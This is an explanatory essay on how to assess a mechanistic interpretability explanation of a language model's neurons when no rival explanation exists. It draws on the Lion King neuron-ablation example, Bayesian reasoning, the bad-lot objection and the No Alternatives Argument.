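# How to judge an explanation of a model's internals when there are few rivals to compare it with

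## What counts as an explanation of a model's internals, and why is there often only one?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, as the study of a trained neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. In one recent demonstration, the language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 of the model's neurons, it answered "Simba".

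The demonstration shows at least that the 18 neurons matter to the answer. Removing them left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, but it was still 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead. The demonstration doesn't show how many of the 18 were necessary or whether a different group could have done the same, as Yavuz points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). It also doesn't show what the neurons compute. A natural reading is that they hold what the model knows about the film and use it to get from Simba to Scar. That may be right, but most people who accept that reading will never have seen another. Interpretability researchers often have only one candidate explanation, meaning one specific account of which internal parts produce a behaviour and what those parts compute.

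### What there is to explain

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the results. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the hidden units of that block are the neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as the single number it outputs on a given input. For example, a neuron might output 2.5 on a question about Paris and 0 on a question about tax law. "Activation" also refers to the vector, or list of numbers, that a larger part of the model outputs.

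In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a situation that is odd by the standards of natural science. Researchers know every weight of the network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any number at any point, but they still do not know how the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use David Marr's three levels for analysing a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and what physically carries the algorithm out. For a neural network, the physical level is matrix multiplication on chips, which is already well understood, and the missing knowledge is mostly about the algorithm.

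An explanation at that level needs two components, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" and the "where". The "what" is an algorithm simpler than the network, and the "where" identifies which parts of the network carry out each step. In the paper's example of an image model that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. Without the locations, the explanation would only describe how some network could recognise rectangles, and without the algorithm it would only list the parts that matter. The Lion King demonstration has a very exact "where" but a rather limited "what", the label "Lion King".

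An explanation of a model's internals must also do more than get the outputs right. One pupil may know by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 while another works it out on paper, and both give the same answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, the general word for how closely an explanation matches what the model does. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Interpretability researchers want the second kind, which is much harder to check.

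### Features and circuits

Researchers explain a model's internals in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they take to stand for something, often defined formally as a direction in the space of possible activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve. In the simplest case one neuron is one feature, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

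The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was a response to this problem. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. For example, part of a model might output 4,000 numbers on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The SAE might approximately rebuild them as 8 times a direction found in text about Paris plus 3 times one found in text about towers, with every other feature at zero. The researcher then studies those two directions instead of the 4,000 numbers.

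Whether this detour is necessary is now disputed. The usual justification was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay behind the Lion King demonstration, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are still not understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. The dispute matters for judging an explanation because the choice between neurons and SAE features determines the terms in which the explanation can be stated.

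A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. For example, to answer a question that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the model has to find the state that contains the city, and then that state's capital. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits for questions of this type and found a cluster of neurons that they labelled "say a capital". In most of their examples, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by varying the strength of a single neuron in the cluster. This is decent evidence that the neuron belongs to the second step.

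### Changing a part to see what happens

Some methods only observe a model's weights and activations. Others intervene by changing them, and most claims about circuits rest on interventions.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, and the different ways of doing it are not equivalent. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2.5 on every question about a capital city. A researcher can set the output to zero, to its average over many prompts (2.5), or to its value on another capital question (perhaps 2.4). All three are called ablation, but only the first changes the output by much.

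Patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with that part's activation on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", saves the activation of one part, and writes it into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part probably carries information about which country the prompt names.

Causal abstraction is the more demanding claim that a simple algorithm and the network respond alike when someone changes matching parts of each. For example, XOR is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes two intermediate values, P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("both inputs are 1"), and outputs 1 when P is true and Q is false. A researcher suspects that a neuron in a small network holds Q. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 1), saves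 that neuron's activation and writes it into the run on (1, 0). The matching change in the algorithm makes Q true and leaves P true, so the output changes from 1 to 0. If the network's output also changes from 1 to 0, the algorithm and the network agree on this swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the model and the explanation agree. Two binary inputs give four possible cases, and therefore 16 ordered pairs to try. Agreement on 12 of them is an IIA of 0.75. Nobody can try every pair for a real model, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

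A second algorithm for XOR computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and outputs 1 if either holds. It also gets every output right but posits different steps, so it is a rival to the first. Two explanations are rivals when they answer the same question about the same model and cannot both be correct. According to Méloux and colleagues, rivals can propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation of what a model's computation is for and an explanation of its steps are not rivals, because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues found real conflicts in tiny networks, where several algorithms all reached an IIA of 1.

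### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies, according to which component comes first.

In "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit, usually by altering components one at a time, measuring how much each change affects the output, and keeping the components that matter. The researcher then tests the circuit by measuring circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model. If they differ on 5 prompts out of 100, the error is 0.05. After that, the researcher asks what the parts do, typically by collecting the inputs that activate each part most strongly and looking for what they have in common. A good interpretation should be consistent, meaning that running a step of the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same answer as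 translating first and then running the algorithm's own step.

In the opposite approach, "what-then-where", the researcher first writes down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour, then searches the activations for places that correspond to its intermediate values, using IIA as the score. One search method, Distributed Alignment Search, uses gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains the networks. It can also find a value that several neurons represent jointly.

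The two routes leave different things to human judgment. The first requires a person or an automated labeller to assign meaning to the parts afterwards. The second starts with an algorithm whose meaning is already known, but somebody has to think of that algorithm.

### Why candidates are few

Somebody has to think of an algorithm before it can be tested and given an IIA score, and this is the first bottleneck. Méloux and colleagues report that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. Earlier work proposed a few by hand, out of a vast space of possible ones.

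A computer can search for circuits, but there are usually too many subsets of components to test them all. Yavuz could measure every subset of a group of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. The 18 neurons of the Lion King group have 262,144 subsets. With 300 components there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a language model has far more than 300 neurons. Researchers therefore score components individually. This typically produces one circuit, and it doesn't identify the runner-up or an entirely different circuit that would have done just as well.

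Another reason there is often only one explanation is the time and labour it takes to validate a hypothesis about a network's internals, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey of the field's open problems. A team that has spent months on one account has little reason to begin again on a second. Some of this work is now becoming easier. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using those descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages on which a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This should make labelling a model's parts much less laborious, but even many good descriptions of individual neurons do not by themselves provide a second account of how the model answers a riddle.

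The last reason there is often only one explanation lies with the researchers. Sharkey and colleagues complain that people in the field often treat hypotheses as conclusions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this happens because interpretability researchers tacitly assume each behaviour has a single explanation, and because people in general like a coherent story and want a settled answer. Their psychological evidence is about people at large, so it only weakly supports a claim about this field. Still, the incentives all favour stopping once an account fits, because the work then looks finished.

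### Mechanism, artefact and three ways to be wrong

The mechanism is the set of internal steps that produce the behaviour. An artefact is a finding that comes from the method, the data or the intervention rather than from anything the model learned to do. A lone explanation can fail to describe the mechanism in three ways, which need different remedies.

The finding may be an artefact of the analysis. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to text about the *Titanic*. An analysis tool wrongly reported that this neuron also had unrelated functions. Often the neuron was responding to places where the word "boat" was about to come, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In the Lion King case, the random-neuron comparison gives some protection against this error because it rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would change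 the answer.

An explanation can identify a real part of a model and still give it the wrong role. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated subjects: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. The machine-written summary of what activates this neuron does not mention the name. Yavuz found a group of neurons that a model's answers about capital cities clearly depended on, but their activations hardly changed from one question to the next, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

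Cammarata reports a more consequential mistake of this kind. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out, and the example helped convince much of the field that superposition occurs. The connections were real, but Cammarata now believes that nothing reads the car feature back out. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this type.

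Finally, an explanation can be correct but incomplete. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts along several paths, and that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Yavuz likewise found, for many of the riddles tested on smaller models, two non-overlapping groups of neurons, either of which was enough to change the answer. A researcher could describe one path correctly, but an engineer who took it for the whole mechanism and disabled it could find the model still giving the same answer.

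## Does being the only available explanation give a reason to believe it?

People often believe something because it would explain what they have seen. Someone who finds breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table one morning concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, after the title of a 1965 article by Gilbert Harman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states the textbook rule, which is to start with some evidence and a list of candidate explanations and infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true.

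Scientists also reason this way, sometimes with only one candidate explanation. The physicist J. J. Thomson observed that cathode rays carry negative charge and that electric and magnetic fields bend them just as they would bend negatively charged particles. He could "see no escape" from the conclusion that the rays were such particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was presumably the only plausible explanation he could think of. The explanation was correct, since the particles were electrons, but it is less clear that the lack of an alternative was part of the reason to believe it.

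### The bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the rule compares the candidates only with one another, yet people use it to conclude that the winner is true. If every candidate is false, the winner is merely "the best of a bad lot". Anyone who thinks the winner is probably true must therefore already think that the truth is probably among the candidates, and van Fraassen saw no reason to suppose that people have a special gift for including it.

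Being the only available explanation is not evidence that an explanation is true. Picking the best explanation from any list assumes that the truth is probably on the list. This is a bigger problem when the list has one entry, because the researcher then has to assume that the explanation is probably true in order to conclude that it is.

Adding "none of the above" to the list of explanations guarantees that something on the list is true, but "none of the above" explains nothing. Dellsén illustrates this with a burglary in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Somebody comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a break-in" explains all of this, so it beats "there was no break-in", which explains none of it. But a silly explanation would also beat its own denial, because a bare denial makes no predictions.

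### Rivals that nobody had thought of

A scientist might answer van Fraassen that experts, at least, are good at listing the possible explanations. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that history counts against this answer. One of his examples is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply, collect in the reproductive cells and later direct the growth of the offspring. The theory explained a great deal, including why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow lost limbs, and why a trait can disappear for generations and then return.

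In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's features by way of the gemmules. Darwin missed a quite different kind of explanation, the one used in modern genetics, in which parent and child resemble each other because both grow from hereditary material that they share. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, report that Darwin failed to see this as a serious contender even when Francis Galton presented such a theory. Stanford's case study, *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, uses the episode to support the claim that scientists have repeatedly overlooked rivals that the evidence of the day already supported well and that later scientists adopted.

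Stanford expects the problem to be worst in domains far from human perception, such as the very small. Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, so nothing is hidden from them in the way the material of heredity was hidden from Darwin. But they still have to imagine an algorithm that those activations carry out, and everyday experience is little help with that.

### How likely is the evidence if the explanation is false?

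Probability theory gives the objection a more exact form. Let H be the explanation and E the evidence. Bayes' rule says how probable H is once E is known:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before seeing evidence E. P(E|H) measures fit, or how probable E is if H is true. The difficult term is P(E|not H), the probability of E if H is false. When H is the only candidate, "not H" is the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has listed.

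Suppose H has a prior of 0.3 and fits the evidence very well, with P(E|H) = 0.95. If the evidence would be rare without H, with P(E|not H) = 0.05, the probability of H rises to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 0.89. If the evidence would be common without H, with P(E|not H) = 0.8, the probability rises only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or about 0.34. Even a perfect fit of 1.0 would raise that only to about 0.35. With this prior and P(E|H) = 0.95, H is more likely true than false only if P(E|not H) is below about 0.41.

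So good fit alone settles little. The most important number, P(E|not H), is an average over all the ways in which H could be false, each weighted by how probable it is. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would take a complete list of rivals. In a discussion with Leonard Savage published in 1962 and reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

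We can still say something about whether the number is high or low. In the Lion King demonstration, let H be the claim that the 18 neurons carry information about the film that the model uses to get from Simba to Scar. The evidence is that the answer changes to "Simba". The random-neuron comparison removes only one part of the catch-all.

Two of Yavuz's findings suggest that the number may still be fairly high. When the smaller models failed a two-step question, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. "Simba" is the same kind of mistake, and a model might well make it after any damage that disrupts the second step, whether or not the damaged neurons are related to the film.

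The other finding is that setting all 12 capital-city neurons with nearly constant activations to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions, the answer stayed the same. So a group with no detectable information about the particular question passed the same random-neuron comparison as the Lion King group.

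Neither finding is about the 18 neurons themselves, and some evidence points the other way. The groups that Yavuz found for two-step riddles had much weaker effects on riddles about other subjects, so they were not simply used for answering any two-step question. For the Lion King claim, 0.8 may be too pessimistic, but 0.05 looks very hard to defend.

### Can the inference be rescued?

Some philosophers think van Fraassen's objection is mistaken. According to Jonah Schupbach, van Fraassen blames the rule for poor inputs. Modus ponens ("if A then B; A; therefore B") also yields false conclusions when someone starts from false premises, and nobody counts that against modus ponens. If the objection worked, it would count against every form of inference.

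Dellsén replies convincingly that the candidates are not premises. Unlike modus ponens, inference to the best explanation can lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion. Suppose you hear scratching and little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. The only explanations you have thought of are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. It is true that you heard the noises, and true that the prank is the best explanation you have considered. But a prank is still very improbable, because there is probably a mouse.

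Schupbach could say that the inference works as long as the list contains the truth. But that would only shift the problem from the rule to the Lion King researcher without making it smaller, because the researcher's list has one entry, and they would first have to establish by other means that the film reading is true.

Stathis Psillos and Peter Lipton appeal instead to background knowledge. They argue that what scientists already know filters out most of the bad candidate explanations. Iranzo (2001) answers in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* that the background theories were themselves chosen from earlier lists, which may have been bad lots too. The appeal to background knowledge is weak in interpretability, whatever its merits in physics, because researchers still disagree about whether neurons or SAE features are the right units to explain.

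Iranzo's own defence applies directly to the lone explanation. Scientists often have only one account that fits, and Iranzo holds that they can be justified in believing it without comparing it with anything. Their justification comes from how good the explanation is by standards such as simplicity and the variety of facts it covers. The mere possibility of a better explanation does not remove this justification. That would require grounds for thinking that a better one probably exists, and Iranzo finds none that apply in every case. For example, one can always construct a rival with the same observable consequences by adding superfluous assumptions to a theory, but the rival explains nothing better than the original did.

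Iranzo is right that comparison with rivals is not strictly necessary. Bayes' rule has no term for the number of rivals considered, and P(E|not H) can be low even if nobody has stated a rival. But Iranzo also accepts that believing that better explanations probably exist would undermine the justification, and interpretability researchers have specific reasons to worry about rivals. Méloux and colleagues found rivals in tiny networks that differed in substance, rather than being one theory with superfluous additions. On Iranzo's view, then, someone who believes the film reading must show that it is a good explanation in its own right, and must also have some reason to think that the Lion King case is unlike those networks.

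Others accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave allows the inference only if the best explanation is also "satisfactory", and Lipton only if it is "good enough". This would rule out the inference in the cheese example, but according to both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Dellsén, nobody has said what "good enough" means. Davey also observes in *There Are No Bad Lots* that if meeting the standard is enough to justify belief, the rest of the rule is redundant. A lower standard can still allow unjustified conclusions. Suppose you wake to a filthy kitchen, you are angry with one of your two flatmates, and you conclude that this flatmate made the mess. The explanation is plausible, but you aren't justified in believing it, because in your anger you never thought of the other flatmate.

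A researcher who wanted to judge whether the explanation of the Lion King neurons is "good enough" would have to define that standard before seeing the results. For instance, they could require that removing the neurons also make the model fail several other questions about the film. This would at least make the claim easier to refute, although the number of questions to require would still be a matter of judgment.

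Davey's own solution is to widen the list to all the explanations that are easily available, including ones you would think of if you calmed down, asked a colleague or opened a textbook. If you are justified in believing that H is the best of these, you are justified in believing H. The angry flatmate doesn't meet this condition, and neither does someone who forgets to consider mice.

The case is harder when experts have investigated thoroughly and still know very little. Davey imagines searching a strange forest for Bigfoot by day and night, with hidden cameras, and finding nothing. The best easily available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot in the forest. But the forest has repeatedly surprised you, and you have little idea what else lives there. Davey concludes that "no Bigfoot" is still a conjecture. You are not yet justified in believing even that it is the *best* explanation,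 because that would require some reason to expect it to remain the best as more evidence arrives.

This protects the rule but makes its premise very hard to establish. The Lion King researcher would have to test the obvious rivals, starting with the idea that the neurons help with the second step of many riddles. An easy way to test that would be to remove the same 18 neurons during riddles about other films. If a long and competent search turns up no rival, that may itself be evidence for the film reading (this is the No Alternatives Argument). The researcher would also need reason to expect the film reading to remain the best explanation. Interpretability still looks rather like Davey's forest in this respect. For example, Cammarata's first reading of the car-and-dog circuit did not remain the best explanation.

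The remaining option is to draw a weaker conclusion. Theo Kuipers proposes inferring only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than the others, which doesn't help when there are no others. Dellsén proposes adopting the best available explanation as a working hypothesis to organise further research. This is the easiest standard for the Lion King researcher to meet. The researcher may use the film reading to choose the next experiment but may not yet report it as what the neurons do. It is also the only one of these positions on which being the only available explanation counts in an explanation's favour, since a researcher needs some hypothesis to start from.

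### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Philosophers of science call an explanation with this lesser status a how-possibly explanation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) defines it as one that shows how a phenomenon could occur in principle, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism responsible for it. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a how-possibly explanation. Schelling put two kinds of token on a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The grid became segregated even when the threshold was only about a third. The model shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but it doesn't show why any real city is segregated.

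How-possibly explanations are useful, but they can be mistaken for accounts of what actually happens. Darwin's contemporaries mostly avoided this mistake. Darwin was privately confident of pangenesis, but Novick and Scholl find that other biologists regarded it as at most a possible mechanism. George Henry Lewes, a generally friendly critic, agreed that it brought together more facts than any earlier theory, but complained that the only evidence for gemmules and their remarkable properties was the facts they were supposed to explain.

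Novick and Scholl trace this complaint to an old standard, which requires showing that the proposed cause exists, that it can produce the effect, and that it is responsible for the effect in the case at hand. Explanatory power may help show that the cause is responsible, but showing that it exists and can produce the effect requires separate evidence.

Later work in genetics supplied it. In fruit flies, a mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so some eggs receive both and others receive neither. Calvin Bridges found that daughters with both of their mother's X chromosomes had all of her sex-linked traits, such as white eyes, and none of their father's. Sons whose only X came from their father had his sex-linked traits instead. These flies had the same parents as their ordinary siblings and differed only in where an X chromosome came from. It is hard to think of anything other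 than the chromosome that could explain this.

The case for DNA developed in a similar way. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA extracted from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could pass a heritable trait to another. Sceptics suspected that some protein in the extract caused the effect. The group then showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein also eliminated the effect, and later extracts contained no more than 0.02% protein. Even so, at a meeting in 1954 one scientist suggested that the DNA might only be protecting a tiny amount of active protein. Nobody had listed every rival explanation, but few could still fit the results. In Bayesian terms, the experiments had lowered P(E|not H), and nobody had needed to compute it.

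Unlike gemmules, the 18 Lion King neurons certainly exist, but they may not have the property attributed to them in the film reading. To test competence, a researcher could copy their activations from a question about *The Lion King* into one about another film and see whether the answer moves towards *The Lion King*.

Yavuz ran a related test on three smaller models. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the full riddle made the model begin its answer with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never changed the answer. But copying activations from an unrelated riddle into the 12 selected neurons also typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. Much of the effect therefore came from disruption that would have occurred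 whether or not the neurons had anything to do with Simba.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, which suggests that the region is essential to singing. But if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by upsetting circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it contributes. To establish a role, a researcher has to say what operation the part performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

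If the film reading is right, removing the 18 neurons should impair the model's answers to other questions that depend on the same facts about the film. It should not affect two-step riddles about geography or stop the model from finding Simba. Even if these predictions held, a fuller account would still have to connect the neurons to the rest of the computation. For that work, Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend the methods of the life sciences, which divide a behaviour into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the system, and check the assignments by systematic manipulation.

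Suzuki and Sugawara treat how-possibly and how-actually explanations as the two ends of a continuum, which suits interpretability well because parts of the same claim can be at different points on it. The claim that these 18 neurons matter to the answer "Scar" is already close to the how-actually end, but the claim that they matter because they carry information about *The Lion King* is much nearer the how-possibly end.

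## How much does a failed search for rivals count?

Suppose the Lion King researcher spends months looking for another account of what the 18 neurons do, and finds none. Most people would feel that this is some evidence for the existing account. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out to prove that it is. They were thinking mainly of physics, where many people trust string theory even though present experiments are far from able to test its distinctive predictions. They trust it partly because physicists have failed to find anything else that does the same job.

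Dawid and colleagues argue that a failed search for rivals can be evidence for a theory such as string theory, even though the theory doesn't predict what physicists will think of. They reason that the failed search and the theory's chances of success both depend on how many rivals exist. If there are few, a search will probably find none, and the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be right. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compare this to yellow fingers, which don't cause heart disease but are evidence of it because smoking causes both.

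### The theorem

Let H be the hypothesis that scientists already have. The argument uses four variables:

- T is the claim that H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y is the number of alternatives to H that meet the field's theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem, the scientists' ability and their tools.
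- F is the observation that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none.

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Once you know how many alternatives exist, hearing that nobody has found one tells you nothing more about T.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
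4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. You are unsure how many alternatives there are. Specifically, you think that either of two numbers could be right, and the larger one would make both T and F less likely.

From these Dawid and colleagues prove that P(T|F) > P(T), so finding no alternative raises the probability that H is empirically adequate. Write y for the prior probability of a given number of alternatives, d for that of a given difficulty, t for the probability of T given the number of alternatives, and f for the probability of F given both the number and the difficulty. Then

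$$P(T,F)-P(T)\,P(F)=\sum_{j}\sum_{i<k} d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)\,(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

Each term compares a smaller number of alternatives, i, with a larger one, k. Neither bracket can be negative, because fewer alternatives never make T or F less likely. The fifth assumption ensures that at least one term is positive, so the sum is too. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as you aren't certain that there are.

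Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem guarantees only that the support is greater than zero, so the support may be negligible. Dawid and colleagues themselves point out that finding no alternative also raises the probability that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may raise that probability more than it raises the probability of T.

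### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H has no rivals with probability 0.3 and many with probability 0.7. If it has none, P(T) is 0.9 rather than 1, because the truth may violate a constraint that everybody has accepted. If it has many, P(T) is 0.2. Before anyone searches, P(T) is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If rivals exist, a strong search would miss them with probability 0.2. A search always finds none when there are none, so the strong search has a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 chance of finding none. If it finds none, the probability that there are no rivals rises to 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, and P(T) also rises to about 0.68. A weak search would miss existing rivals with probability 0.95, so P(T) is only 0.42 after it finds none.

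Usually nobody knows how good the search was. If a strong search and a weak one were equally likely beforehand, finding no rivals raises P(T) from 0.41 to about 0.50. The probability that the search was weak rises more, from 0.5 to 0.69.

It also leaves H about as likely to be wrong as right. Dardashti and Hartmann distinguish confirming a theory, which only requires raising its probability, from accepting it, which requires at least a probability above one half. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 5% confirms it but is not enough to justify accepting it.

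### Are the assumptions right?

*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without assuming that the number of alternatives is independent of how complex the problem is, so the argument still holds. But without independence, the size of the effect can change a good deal. A larger network plausibly allows more rival explanations and makes each one harder to find. Suppose, in the example, that the search has a 0.8 probability of being weak if there are many rivals and 0.2 if there are none. Finding no rival then raises P(T) to 0.44 instead of 0.50.

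van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, raises the more basic objection that the proof begs the question against empiricists, meaning people who think that only evidence about a hypothesis's own subject matter can confirm it. They have no reason to grant that P(T) depends on the number of alternatives. Dawid and colleagues defend this dependence by saying that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data, so they do better when there are fewer. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists hold H for reasons rather than picking it at random, and that it is unclear why those reasons should weaken if H has a million unknown alternatives instead of a hundred.

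In interpretability, though, the dependence is hard to deny. No two rivals can both be correct, so the probabilities of an explanation and its rivals cannot add up to more than 1. If the film reading has nine rivals that fit the same results, the ten accounts have an average probability of at most 0.1. The film reading may deserve more than the average, but someone who gives it 0.8 leaves only 0.2 for the other nine together, and needs a reason for doing so.

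Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1, and five of them imply some background hypothesis. When one of those five is ruled out, the background hypothesis becomes less probable, and van Basshuysen argues that the other four should therefore fall to about 0.099. This counts the same evidence twice, because ordinary conditioning gives each of the nine remaining hypotheses a probability of 1/9, which already reflects the background hypothesis's fall from 0.5 to 4/9.

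Whether losing a rival makes an explanation more credible depends on why the rival was ruled out. Suppose the film reading and one of its rivals were both stated in terms of features from the same SAE, and the SAE turned out to be unreliable. The film reading would have one fewer rival, but it would be less credible than before.

### Adequate to which observations?

T is a weaker claim than the claim that the theory is true. Dawid and colleagues chose it because a theory has endless rivals that, as Iranzo noted, differ from it only in superfluous assumptions. If all of these counted as alternatives, no search could suggest that there were few. Dawid and colleagues therefore count theories as one if their predictions are exactly the same. The Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics count as one theory, for example, though they describe what particles do very differently.

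An interpretability researcher has to be stricter, because the aim is to explain what happens inside the model. The two algorithms for XOR described earlier always give the same outputs. If outputs were the only observations, the argument would treat the algorithms as one theory, and a search for alternatives could not show which one the network uses. To tell them apart, the researcher has to count the results of interventions among the observations. Even that may not be enough. Méloux and colleagues' competing algorithms all reached an IIA of 1, so if IIA were the only test, T would be true of every one of them.

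Dawid and colleagues also count two theories as one if they differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. From the 1980s onwards, physicists believed strongly that nothing else could account for the data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of the mechanism. But the lack of alternatives supported only the general principle, and physicists had no particular confidence in any one version of it.

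The same restriction applies to the Lion King case. A long search that finds no other way to answer the riddle might support the claim that the model identifies Simba on its way to "Scar". It would not support the claim that these 18 neurons make that identification, because that claim has a huge number of close rivals that nobody has examined.

### What the search could have found

In the worked example, let s be the probability that the search would find a rival if there were any. The gain in P(T) from finding none is

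$$P(T\mid F)-P(T)=\frac{0.3\times0.7\times(0.9-0.2)\times s}{1-0.7\,s}$$

P(T) doesn't rise at all when s is 0, and it rises to 0.9 when s is 1. A failed search counts only to the extent that it could have found a rival, so even months of work don't raise P(T) if the method could never have produced one.

More searchers help only if they can find different things. Suppose four teams each have an even chance of missing the rivals. If their chances are independent, P(T) rises to about 0.81 when all four find none. If they all use the same method and always miss the same rivals, P(T) stays at 0.52, the same as with one team. This is a serious worry in interpretability, where many teams use similar tools. For example, removing neurons one at a time is poorly suited to finding a mechanism with a backup, and Yavuz's results suggest that backups are common.

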